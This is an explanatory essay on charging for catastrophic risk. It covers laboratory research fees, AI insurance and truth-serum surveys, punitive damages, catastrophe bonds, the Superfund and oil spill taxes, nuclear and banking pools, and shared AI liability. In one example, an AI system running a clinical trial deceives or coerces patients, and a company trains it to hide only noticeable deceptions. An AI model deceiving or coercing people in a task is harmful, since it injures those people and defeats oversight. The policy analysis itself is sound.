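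The second way is for a public body to assess the risk, convert it into dollars and collect the charge. This would also cover harm that no court could trace, such as an attack by terrorists who had learned from a published paper. Gryphon thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. But the assessors would have no money at stake, and laboratories would lobby them for low estimates. If the assessors published their assumptions, critics could challenge each number, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did with Fouchier's.

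Either approach could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, just as experience rating can discourage employers from reporting injury claims, and people would then learn less about how accidents happen. Farquhar and colleagues would forbid insurers from raising premiums after an accident, or have the public assessors ignore recent ones. This would protect reporting, but some of the best evidence about a particular laboratory couldn't affect its price. They also suggest setting one price for each category of research to reduce paperwork. That flat charge would give a laboratory no reason to buy better safety cabinets.

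The estimates differ so much that the charge is hard to apply, but it can still be useful. A funder who is 99 percent sure that Fouchier is right, and gives a 1 percent chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, should charge the average of the two weighted by those probabilities, for the reason given in the section on taxes. The charge would be about $20 million a year.

### Asking the experts, and paying them to be honest

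For advanced AI, estimators don't even have infection reports from a similar activity to start from. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the American government cover the cost of a disaster for AI developers and charge them a fee in return. Every company that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part. The fee for each training run would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

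A government agency would set a dollar value on the harm from each kind of disaster. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts, government agencies, insurers and the developers themselves. If the agency valued a disaster at $1 trillion and the survey put its probability at 1 in 10,000 for a given run, the fee would be $100 million.

Trout wants to include the developers because they know the most about their systems. But they would also pay the fee, so they have an obvious reason to understate the risk. To encourage honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The method then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is:

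score = ln(x / y)

- x is the share of respondents who gave that answer.
- y is the average share that respondents predicted for it. (It is a geometric average, so the averages for different answers needn't add up to 100 percent.)

The method also pays separately for accurate predictions.

Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a certain disaster is above or below 1 in 1,000. Sixty percent of experts say "above", and the rest say "below". Those who said "above" had predicted that half of the group would choose "above", while those who said "below" had predicted that a third would. The geometric average of the predictions for "above" is 42.5 percent, so that answer scores ln(0.6/0.425), or 0.34. The geometric average for "below" is 56 percent, but only 40 percent chose it, so it scores −0.34.

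Experts do best by answering honestly if they think most others will too. This is because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes "above" expects half the group to agree, but she also knows that those who believe "below" will predict a smaller share for "above". She therefore expects "above" to be more common than the average prediction. The same reasoning applies to an expert who believes "below".

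A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from the survey payment. Trout suggests making the payments very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Ignoring the answers removes the developer's reason to lie about its own risk but gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger from its competitors. He would also keep developers to a small minority of respondents, fine them heavily for collusion, reward whistleblowers, and forbid participants from running their own surveys of the experts shortly beforehand.

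Even if the truth serum worked perfectly, it would only produce honest opinions. The payments depend on what other respondents say, not on whether a disaster happens, so experts who all relied on the same mistaken argument would still be paid for reporting their conclusions honestly. One outlier could also determine the fee, since the agency should charge for the average estimate. If nine experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in a million and a tenth put it at 1 in 100, the fee would be about $1 billion instead of $1 million. The truth serum can encourage the tenth expert to say what she thinks, but the agency still wouldn't know whether she is right.

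Trout criticizes the old indemnity fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. The fee he proposes could have the same defect. If the survey question is about "an AI trained on compute x", as in his example, a developer can reduce its fee only by training a smaller model. Rewarding other precautions would require questions about particular developers or safety measures, and respondents would need to know a lot about each.

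Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research that the companies choose. Under a formula called quadratic financing, the government adds more money to projects that more companies contribute to. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get $16 million if four companies gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one company gave $4 million. This would help pay for research that benefits every developer, which no company wants to fund alone.

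In his later article on insurance, Trout draws on conversations with private insurers and thinks a few might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He expects nobody to sell cover much above $500 million. He now favors requiring the leading companies to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that they would own together, sharing its losses. He expects such an insurer to study the risk more seriously because it would have so much to lose. But he accepts that premiums may depend mostly on crude measures such as the size of a company's operations, which would discourage excessive activity more than carelessness.

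### Punitive damages for lucky escapes

The law professor Gabriel Weil would wait for a small accident and then charge the company for the risk it took of causing a catastrophe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and recruits patients by deceiving or coercing them. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. The $2 billion would be split among the patients as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

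Some accidents reveal more about the danger of a catastrophe than others, so Weil gives a formula for dividing up the total in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- CP is the harm that this plaintiff suffered.
- CT is the total expected harm from accidents small enough to pay for.
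- EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to this plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure over all the small harms.

If half of the patients had injuries with an EP of 1 and the other half had injuries with an EP of 0.2, EA would be 0.6. Each patient in the first half would receive $33.3 million, each patient in the second half would receive $6.7 million, and the total would still be $2 billion.

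A company facing this rule might try to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely, for example by training the system to avoid minor deceptions that people would notice. Weil argues that this wouldn't reduce the punitive damages the company expects to pay, because if it halved CT, each dollar of the remaining harm would carry twice the punitive damages. Reducing N would always lower the expected damages. The EP term also directs the punitive damages to the accidents whose prevention would make a catastrophe less likely.

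This answer depends on whether CT means the harm expected in advance or the harm that occurred. Suppose the clinical trial accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening. If CT is the $10 million of harm the patients suffered, the company pays $2 billion when the accident happens, so its expected payment is only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it imposed. If CT is the $1 million of harm expected in advance, punitive damages total $20 billion and the expected payment is the full $2 billion. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he also writes that estimating it is really a matter of adding up the harm the system has done. A jury that did that would charge too little, and companies could lower their expected payments by making small accidents rarer.

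If the jury did use the expected harm, the judgment-proof problem would return as small accidents became rarer. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the damages in this example would be $2 trillion. A company worth $100 billion could pay the full amount only if the small accident had at least a 1 in 50 chance of happening. If the company eliminated small accidents entirely, it would pay nothing. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents. He suggests that legislatures also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then estimate the risk before anything had gone wrong.

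In the basic scheme, the jury estimates the probability after hearing experts from both sides. Weil thinks a jury would be better placed to do this than a regulator because it would know how the system had failed. But he also says the estimate should be the one a reasonable person would have made when the company trained or deployed the system, and that the accident should not change it. The accident could suggest which dangers to investigate, but the probability would have to come from tests of what the system can do and whether it tends to do it. Cross-examination can expose a badly designed test, but it can't establish whether the right answer was 0.2 percent or 0.002 percent, which in the example is the difference between $2 billion and $20 million.

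Trout argued in a 2024 paper that such estimates would vary widely between courts, and that companies might decide good lawyers were a better investment than safety. He also doubts that the damages would be constitutional. Courts have been reluctant to allow punitive damages many times larger than the plaintiff's harm, and in Weil's example they are 200 times larger. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil admits would be hard to prove in most cases involving AI. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but legislation would let companies know the rules before they deployed anything.

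### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors already take on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposed that AI developers issue them too. The investors' money would be held in a separate fund, so it could pay victims even if the developer went bankrupt. Investors would estimate the probability of a disaster with the help of a safety index based on independent audits, and developers with better scores would pay less interest.

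The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2 percent of their money a year on average and would demand 10 to 14 percent in interest. Historically, catastrophe bonds have paid investors the expected loss plus two to five times that amount, so a 12 percent rate could mean an expected loss of 2 to 4 percent. That range is narrow compared with the disagreement over laboratory research, but it reflects only how investors have priced hurricanes and similar risks, which they understand much better.

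If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.05 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. As with ordinary bonds, a regulator who wanted to charge for the whole risk would have to estimate the size of the harm separately.

Investors have their own money at stake, but like insurers they may not find out for a long time that they were wrong. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk was probably higher than developers had assumed. A lack of buyers might also mean that investors didn't know how to price the risk, or didn't want a bond likely to lose its value just as their technology shares fell.

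## Taxes on oil and chemicals that pay for cleanup

A government can charge for a hazard without estimating its probability by taxing something it can count, such as barrels of oil, and using the proceeds to pay for the damage. The United States has done this for toxic waste sites since 1980 and for oil spills since 1990, though the taxes have lapsed for years at a time.

### The Superfund taxes

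Old factories, mines and dumps left thousands of contaminated sites in the United States, and many of their owners went out of business before anyone made them clean up. The 1980 law that created the Superfund program made polluters liable for the cleanup and set up a trust fund for sites where no polluter can pay. Congress financed the fund mainly with taxes, including one on oil that was first set at 0.79 cents a barrel, according to CustomsMobile's *Inflation Adjusted Items for Certain Years*. It also taxed 42 basic chemicals that manufacturers use to make many others, because that was easier than taxing every product.

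In 1986 Congress extended the chemical tax to imported products made from the taxed chemicals. It also added a tax of 0.12 percent on corporate income above $2 million a year, which companies owed whether or not they handled anything hazardous. By the 1990s the oil tax was 9.7 cents a barrel and the chemical tax ranged from 22 cents to $4.87 a ton.

All three taxes expired at the end of 1995, but the liability rules stayed in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025), the program had spent the last of the tax money by the end of fiscal 2003, and general taxpayers have since paid for most of the program. Congress brought back the chemical tax in the 2021 infrastructure law, at double the old rates. It brought back the oil tax in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, at 16.4 cents a barrel, rising with inflation.

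The revived taxes at first raised much less than the government expected. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the program, can spend each year's receipts in the following year.

| Fiscal year in which EPA could spend the money | Forecast | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.55 billion | $1.21 billion |
| 2025 | $2.17 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 2026 | $1.59 billion | $1.61 billion |

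The chemical tax caused most of the shortfall. For 2025 it raised $557 million, less than half its forecast, while the oil tax came within about 11 percent of its own. Imports may be the reason, because customs officials often can't tell how much taxable chemical a finished product contains. The 2026 receipts matched the forecast only because the government had lowered it. For 2027, EPA (2026) reports a forecast of $1.71 billion.

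Congress had meant the taxes to add to the program's regular budget. But in 2024 it cut that budget by $744.5 million, and EPA used tax money to fill the gap (EPA 2025). The president's 2027 budget (Office of Management and Budget) would rely on $1.7 billion in taxes and $290 million in ordinary appropriations. Before the taxes returned, appropriations were about $1.2 billion a year. So, ignoring inflation, about $900 million of the $1.7 billion would replace ordinary appropriations.

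### The oil spill tax

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made those responsible for a spill liable for cleanup, damage to natural resources and some economic losses, usually up to a limit. The act also put into operation the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress had created in 1986 but not put into use.

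The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the government's emergency response, the restoration of natural resources, and claims from people harmed by a spill. The Coast Guard runs the fund, and up to $150 million a year is available without a new vote of Congress. The government tries to recover what it spent from whoever caused the spill. A company that has spent more than its liability limit can claim the excess from the fund.

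The fund can pay at most $1.5 billion for any one spill. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost BP and its partners about $67 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). They paid it directly, so the limit didn't matter. If a small company had been responsible and gone bankrupt, the fund could have covered only about 2 percent of the cost.

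The oil spill tax that financed the fund started at 5 cents a barrel and later rose to 9 cents. Refineries paid it on the crude oil they received, and importers paid it on products such as gasoline. The Superfund oil tax works the same way, so neither tax falls on the ship that might spill the oil. According to The Tax Adviser, the spill tax expired in 1994, returned in 2006, expired again in 2018 and returned in 2020. It expired again on December 31, 2025, as the IRS confirmed in January 2026.

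| Tax | Rate just before it lapsed in the 1990s | Rate in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund, oil | 9.7 cents a barrel | 18 cents a barrel | In force, with no expiry date |
| Superfund, basic chemicals | $0.22 to $4.87 a ton | $0.44 to $9.74 a ton | In force until the end of 2031 |
| Superfund, corporate income | 0.12% above $2 million | None | Congress repealed the expired tax in 2014 |
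| Oil spill fund | 5 cents a barrel | None | Expired at the end of 2025 |

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6627*, the form on which companies report these taxes, give the same 18-cent rate and list the spill tax as expired. Congress does not appear to have revived it as of early October 2026. A bill to repeal the Superfund tax on oil went to the Senate Finance Committee in February 2026 (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Lankford backs bill that would cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup*), and Republicans introduced bills to repeal the Superfund tax on chemicals in 2025.

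The spill tax could lapse with little notice partly because its fund was full. The fund grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, enough for six spills at the maximum payment, and its interest now exceeds its spending. Most banks' deposit insurance premiums fell to zero in the 1990s for the same reason. If the tax is only meant to pay compensation, a full fund is a good reason to stop collecting it. But each new barrel carries the same risk however much the fund holds, so a tax meant to charge for that risk should continue.

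### What a tax on barrels charges for

Suppose a refinery wants to import a million barrels of crude and can hire either of two tankers. The safe tanker has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a $1 billion spill on the voyage, and the unsafe one has a 1 in 6,250 chance. The safe tanker costs $50,000 more to run. The table uses the old spill tax of 9 cents a barrel.

| | Safe ship | Unsafe ship |
|---|---|---|
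| Expected spill cost | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| Tax on the cargo | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Extra running cost | $50,000 | 0 |

If half of all cargoes travel on each kind of ship, the average expected spill cost is $90,000, the same as the tax. Shavell showed that a single rate can do no better. But the refinery owes the same tax whichever ship it hires, so it saves $50,000 by hiring the unsafe one, even though that adds $140,000 in expected damage. If the tax equaled each ship's expected spill cost, the refinery would hire the safe one.

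The tax makes oil slightly more expensive, which should reduce the amount shipped. At $70 a barrel, the 9-cent tax is 0.13 percent of the price. If a 1 percent price increase cut oil use by half a percent, the tax would reduce shipments by about 0.06 percent and the expected spill cost by less than $60 per cargo. Moving every cargo to safe ships would reduce that cost by $70,000 per cargo on average.

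Liability can provide some of the incentive for safety that the tax doesn't. Suppose shipowners must pay the first $400 million of any spill and include that expected cost in what they charge. The unsafe ship then costs $56,000 more in expected liability, just enough to make the safe ship cheaper. If the liability limit were below about $357 million, the refinery would choose the unsafe ship again. The incentive also depends on shipowners having the money, so a separate rule makes them prove in advance that they can pay.

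Congress didn't set the actual tax rates by estimating expected harm, and it's hard to tell whether they are too high or too low. Superfund receipts suggest that companies pay the oil tax on roughly 5.5 billion barrels a year. If the $67 billion cost of Deepwater Horizon were spread over 35 years of oil at that volume, it would come to about 35 cents a barrel, nearly four times the old spill tax. But one spill is weak evidence of the average cost, and BP and its partners paid for this one themselves, so a tax that also covered it would have charged for the same harm twice.

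The tax also doesn't apply to some oil. In 2011 the IRS decided that crude from oil sands was exempt, although the fund pays to clean up spills of it. A court later ruled that taxing crude exports was unconstitutional, and the IRS accepted the ruling, according to its page *Petroleum tax*. A tanker exporting crude from Texas can therefore spill untaxed oil in American waters.

The chemical tax also tracks risk poorly. Acetylene, a gas that disperses if it escapes, and xylene, a liquid solvent that can contaminate groundwater, are both taxed at $9.74 a ton. A factory that recycles all its xylene pays the same rate as one that leaks some into the ground. Much of the money also goes to sites that companies contaminated decades ago, so the total raised reflects past pollution more than present risk.

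### Evidence on spills and waste

Any improvement after 1990 would be hard to attribute to the oil tax, because the tax began in January of that year and Congress rewrote the liability rules in August. The years when the tax lapsed should make a better test, since liability continued without it. No study seems to have used those gaps to measure the tax's effect on spills, and there may be little effect to find, because a 0.06 percent change in shipments would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the number of spills.

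The evidence about liability is better than the evidence about the taxes. The *Bestfoods* decision came in 1998, when no Superfund tax was in force, so the tax can't explain the rise in pollution that followed. The study of strict state cleanup laws compared states that all faced the same federal taxes. Neither measures the effect of the taxes, but both show that companies respond to liability even when the tax doesn't change.

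### Should careful firms pay for careless ones?

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, objects that the tax falls on every chemical manufacturer, including those with no connection to a contaminated site. It says its members have already paid to clean up their own sites, covered the shares of bankrupt companies at sites with several polluters, and contributed to cleanup as taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service reports a related concern that a company subject to both the tax and liability might pay more than the cost of the contamination it caused.

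The industry is right that the tax doesn't single out polluters. The fund also cleans up old mines and landfills, so a refinery's tax may pay for waste that had nothing to do with oil. But repealing the tax wouldn't make the careless firms pay, because at these sites they have gone bankrupt or can't be found. General taxpayers would pay instead, and most of them have even less connection to the waste. Some supporters also argue that the tax collects money from potential polluters while they are still solvent. This addresses the compensation side of the judgment-proof problem, but it doesn't make firms more careful.

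A statement from the industry group, published by Sen. Ted Cruz's office in *Sen. Cruz Files Bill to Repeal Costly Chemical Tax on American Manufacturers*, cites estimates that the chemical taxes could cost the economy nearly $15 billion by the end of 2031. But at current receipts the taxes will raise less than half of that, and most of the money raised is not a loss to the economy, because the government spends it on cleanup that somebody would otherwise have to fund.

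Supporters of the taxes argue that they allow faster cleanup and help victims who have nobody to sue. The spill fund lets the Coast Guard start work while oil is still spreading, before anyone has established who is responsible. EPA can also clean up first and sue later. In 2023, for example, it put $30 million of Superfund tax money into emergency work after a train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. NJ Spotlight News' *Congressional Republicans target Superfund cleanup tax* (2025) quotes an environmental lawyer who says that after the old fund ran out, dangerously polluted sites often went completely unaddressed.

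These are strong arguments for having a fund, but general revenue can also pay for one. When EPA funded a backlog of 49 sites in fiscal 2022, it used part of a $3.5 billion payment from the Treasury because the chemical tax had only just returned. An earmarked tax gives the program more predictable money, since EPA can now spend the receipts without a yearly vote. But Congress can still respond by cutting the rest of the budget, as it did in 2024.

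Letting the spill tax expire probably adds less risk of major oil disasters than an article in Common Dreams argues, because the fund holds $9.6 billion and the tax did little to change anyone's behavior. A better spill tax would give a discount for cargoes that arrive on ships with good inspection records. A refinery knows which ship brought its oil, and the Coast Guard already inspects tankers, so the discount would take much less information than estimating each ship's chance of a spill.

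### The vaccine injury tax

The United States compensates people injured by vaccines from a similar fund. Manufacturers pay 75 cents per dose for each disease that a covered vaccine prevents, so the tax is $2.25 on a measles, mumps and rubella shot and 75 cents on a flu shot. The number of diseases is easy to count but doesn't reliably indicate how often a vaccine causes injuries. Until 1997 each vaccine had its own rate, roughly in line with its expected injury costs, such as $4.56 for a dose against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis and 29 cents for polio. The tax ignores manufacturers' precautions, but this probably matters less than it does with oil, because most of these injuries are rare reactions to a properly made vaccine that a more careful manufacturer couldn't prevent.

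## Charging a whole industry after one member's catastrophe

The oil and chemical taxes collect money before anyone knows how large the damage will be. Under retrospective assessment, a government instead waits for an accident and then bills every firm in the industry. Nobody has to estimate the probability of an accident in advance or keep money in a fund. Supporters also expect firms to become safer, because firms that pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other. The American nuclear industry is the main example.

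### Two layers of cover for a reactor accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cap what reactor owners could owe the public and to make sure that victims would get at least some money. Owners take on all the liability for an accident, and after a severe release of radioactivity they give up most of their legal defenses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money comes in two layers. The first is the $500 million private policy that covers each site. The second is a promise by the owners to pay up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in all. (One of the 95, at San Onofre in California, no longer runs but still belongs to the pool.)

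If a court finds that the two layers may not be enough, the owners owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor. That brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would then have to decide whether to pay any damages above that amount, and the act doesn't specify a source for the money.

Owners owe the same share of the second layer for each reactor, and none has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. The table shows what would happen after accidents of different sizes.

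| Harm to the public | Paid by the site's insurer | Paid for each of the 95 reactors | Years to collect | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | 0 | – | 0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | 2 | 0 |
| $15 billion | $500 million | $153 million | 7 | 0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $166 million | 7 | $83.7 billion |

Once payments passed 15 percent of the available money, a federal court would have to approve a plan for who gets paid first. The limits apply to each reactor that has an accident. If three reactors on one site melted down, as at Fukushima, the industry could owe up to $47.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, so $47.8 billion would cover only about half of a similar loss.

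Payouts for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident didn't come close to these amounts. The insurers had $140 million of cover, according to the NRC. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a lawsuit over residents' economic losses. By the time the last case ended in 2003, they had paid $71 million, about half of their cover. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners would pay.

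Some new reactors may never join the pool, because those that generate less than 100 megawatts need only the first layer of coverage, in a smaller amount. Under the rules in early 2025, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government, rather than the rest of the industry, would pay for any further damage up to a total of $560 million.

### What the owner at fault pays

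The reactor that causes an accident is assessed the same amount as each of the other 94, about 1 percent of the second layer. A company that owns 20 of the reactors would pay about a fifth, no matter whose reactor failed.

If each reactor has a 5 in a million chance of a large release per year, as in the section on accident probabilities, the second layer costs an owner about $79,000 a year per reactor on average, of which only about $800 comes from that reactor's own risk. Halving the reactor's own risk would save the owner about $400 a year in expected assessments. If a release did $100 billion of harm, the same improvement would be worth $250,000 a year to the public.

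The cap also protects owners who could pay more. Suppose a utility worth $50 billion has one reactor. Under ordinary liability, a $100 billion accident would take everything it owns, an expected cost of $250,000 a year. Under the act, it would owe $166 million, an expected cost of about $800 a year. Victims would get more from the pool than from a utility worth less than about $16 billion, but less than from this one.

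These figures leave out other reasons to be careful. An owner would lose the plant itself in a catastrophe, and the NRC can shut down a badly run reactor before an accident. Still, the second layer is a way to compensate people, and by itself it does almost nothing to make an individual owner operate more safely.

### Other industries that have had to pay

More recently, after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the law required the FDIC to charge other banks, on top of their regular premiums, for the cost of protecting the failed banks' uninsured depositors. According to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection*, the agency took each banking organization's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, subtracted the first $5 billion, and charged 3.36 basis points of the remainder every quarter for two years, starting with the first quarter of 2024. The country had more than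 4,000 insured banks, but only 114 banking organizations had enough uninsured deposits to owe anything.

By the autumn of 2025, the FDIC saw that the eighth payment would take the total about $250 million above the estimated cost of $16.7 billion. In December it cut the rate for that payment, due in March 2026, to 2.97 basis points. A bank with $55 billion of uninsured deposits would then pay about $132 million in all. The total could still change, because the failed bank's former parent company is suing the FDIC over a $1.71 billion deposit. If the FDIC has collected too much when the lawsuit ends, the banks will get credits against their regular premiums. If the final cost exceeds what they have paid, they will owe one more assessment.

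The FDIC based the charge on deposits from before the failures, so no bank could shrink its bill by moving money. The charge also fell on banks with the kind of deposits that left Silicon Valley Bank, though it did not account for how likely each bank's depositors were to run.

Insurance companies face similar bills when a competitor fails. Each state has a guaranty fund, which pays the failed company's customers up to a limit, typically about $300,000 per claim. The fund recovers what it can from the failed company's assets and charges the other insurers in the state for the rest. An insurer's share depends on how much it sold in the state in the year or two before the failure, not on how risky it is (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues 2025, *Insurance Guaranty Funds*). Most states collect no more than 1 or 2 percent of an insurer's premiums each year and carry any remaining debt forward.

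These rules give healthy insurers a reason to leave. Suppose an insurer sells $100 million of a state's $5 billion in homeowners' policies, and the fund is $500 million short. The insurer owes 2 percent of the shortfall, or $10 million, which it can pay over five years if the annual cap is 2 percent of its premiums. If it anticipates the failure and halves its sales in time, it owes only about $5 million. If it halves them after the failure, it still owes $10 million but can take ten years to pay.

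Abramson and colleagues studied 48 failures of home insurers between 2000 and 2016. For each surviving insurer, they compared sales in states where the failed company had operated with sales in other states. Sales in the affected states were 6.5 percent lower once the company was in trouble, and 10.5 percent lower after it failed. Sales did not drop significantly in New York, the only state that collects the assessments in advance. New York alone offers few failures to study, but a second comparison supports the finding. The drop was more than twice as large in states where insurers can't deduct the assessments from their taxes as in states where they can.

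Japan had no industry pool when the Fukushima reactors melted down, and its law put unlimited liability on the operator, Tokyo Electric Power. In August 2011 parliament created a public corporation to advance the company money for compensation, and required all nuclear operators to pay into it every year. The contributions settled at about ¥163 billion a year, roughly $1.6 billion at the time. Tokyo Electric, the company at fault, paid about a third of that and also owes extra payments out of its profits. The other operators had to contribute because of an accident at somebody else's plant, under a rule that didn't exist when it happened. They could include the cost in electricity prices, so their customers paid much of it.

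### Do firms police one another?

The best evidence that an industry can regulate itself comes from American nuclear reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident, their owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant, grades it and recommends improvements. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, describes surprisingly successful self-regulation under INPO in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the chief executives meet once a year in a closed session and see all the plants ranked from best to worst.

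INPO can also threaten an owner's license and its executives' jobs. The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the owners created after Three Mile Island, sells it. The mutual insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. An owner that INPO expelled would lose its insurance and could then lose its license. Trout cites Rees's account of how INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by passing damaging information about the company to the NRC.

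But the owners probably founded INPO because they feared a public and regulatory backlash that would hurt every plant in the country, not because they shared the cost of accidents. Congress had introduced the second layer in 1975, at $5 million per reactor, and the owners founded INPO only after the accident four years later. The accident never triggered an assessment, so the other owners paid nothing through the second layer.

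Even today's much larger assessments would give a single owner little reason to act alone. Suppose one reactor is ten times as dangerous as the others. Bringing it down to the average would cut the expected assessment on each of the other reactors by about $7,500 a year, too little to pay for much of an inspection. Across all 94 reactors, the saving would be about $700,000 a year. An industry with a body like INPO can act on that combined saving, but each owner on its own would rather leave the work to others.

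The government also backed self-regulation. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Trout mentions an argument that such self-regulation lasts only as long as the industry fears stricter rules. A shared reputation can also lead firms to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal embarrassing facts about both companies. They settled abruptly, and Trout reports that other plant owners had pressed them to do so.

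Insurers have a financial reason to police each other too, but guaranty funds seem to have made them less careful. *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* (Mayers, Lee and Smith, 1996) examined property and liability insurers around the time that states passed guaranty fund laws, between 1969 and 1982. The insurers' investments became riskier afterward, but the increase was statistically significant only for companies owned by shareholders. The likely explanation is that shareholders, like the owners of banks with insured deposits, can take risks at the guarantor's expense. A mutual insurer's customers are also its owners, so they have less to gain from such risks.

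Bohn and Hall, in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, found that more than a third of failed insurers had increased their premium income by over 50 percent in the two years before failing. Selling policies quickly brings in cash, and if the insurer fails, the guaranty fund pays many of the claims. Fast growth can also ruin an insurer that isn't trying to exploit the guarantee, so this is weaker evidence of moral hazard than it looks. But they also found less of this behavior where regulators had more resources, which suggests that regulators provided the discipline that competitors didn't.

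More recent work finds a smaller problem. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, compared the insurance business that the funds guarantee with the business they don't. The guarantee made little difference to how growth responded to risk, except when an insurer lost an A− rating, an important threshold for customers. For commercial insurers, growth in the unguaranteed business then fell by as much as 14.9 percent relative to the guaranteed business. So the guarantee protects some weak insurers from losing customers, though apparently not most.

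Reactor owners can police each other more easily than insurers can. There are few owners, so one careless owner noticeably endangers the rest, and everyone knows who isn't helping. INPO's inspectors can see how a plant runs, whereas an insurer learns about a competitor mostly from published accounts. INPO can also make it very hard for a member to stay in business. An insurer that thinks a competitor is reckless can complain to the state regulator but can't revoke the competitor's license.

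### Billing survivors at the worst time

An assessment after a catastrophe comes due when an industry is least able to pay. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima, so operators owed contributions for plants that were earning nothing. If American regulators shut most reactors after an accident, the second layer would depend on the owners' other income. Congress limited the yearly payment to $24.7 million per reactor to protect owners, so victims of the largest accidents could wait about seven years for all the money. The pool would also shrink if owners closed their reactors permanently, as they might after an accident that turned the public against nuclear power. Losing 20 reactors would reduce the maximum payment by about $3.3 billion.

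Insurers tend to fail after hurricanes and fires, when homeowners most need companies willing to sell them policies, and the guaranty fund charge pushes healthy insurers out of the same states. A fund that collects in advance, as in New York, avoids this problem. It also collects some money from the firms that later fail, which a retrospective assessment can't do. Silicon Valley Bank paid regular premiums while it was open, but none of the special assessment charged after it failed. But governments often stop collecting once a fund looks full, as the FDIC did for most banks in the 1990s.

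Careful firms object to paying for careless ones, and the chemical companies made the same complaint about Superfund. The objection is stronger in one way when firms are charged after an accident, because everyone then knows whose fault it was. But the surviving firms usually get something in return. Reactor owners get a cap on their own liability, and large banks with many uninsured deposits benefited when the government stopped the panic in 2023. It also seems fairer to charge firms for an accident they could have helped prevent. That justifies charging reactor owners, who can inspect each other's plants through INPO, much better than it justifies charging insurers.

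### Sharing liability among AI companies

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a similar rule for the developers of the most advanced AI systems. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. Riskier developers would owe more, under a formula that might include the computing power they use, the number of parameters in their models (the values that training adjusts) and their revenue from AI. Friedman models the rule on guaranty funds and the formula on the FDIC's risk-based charges.

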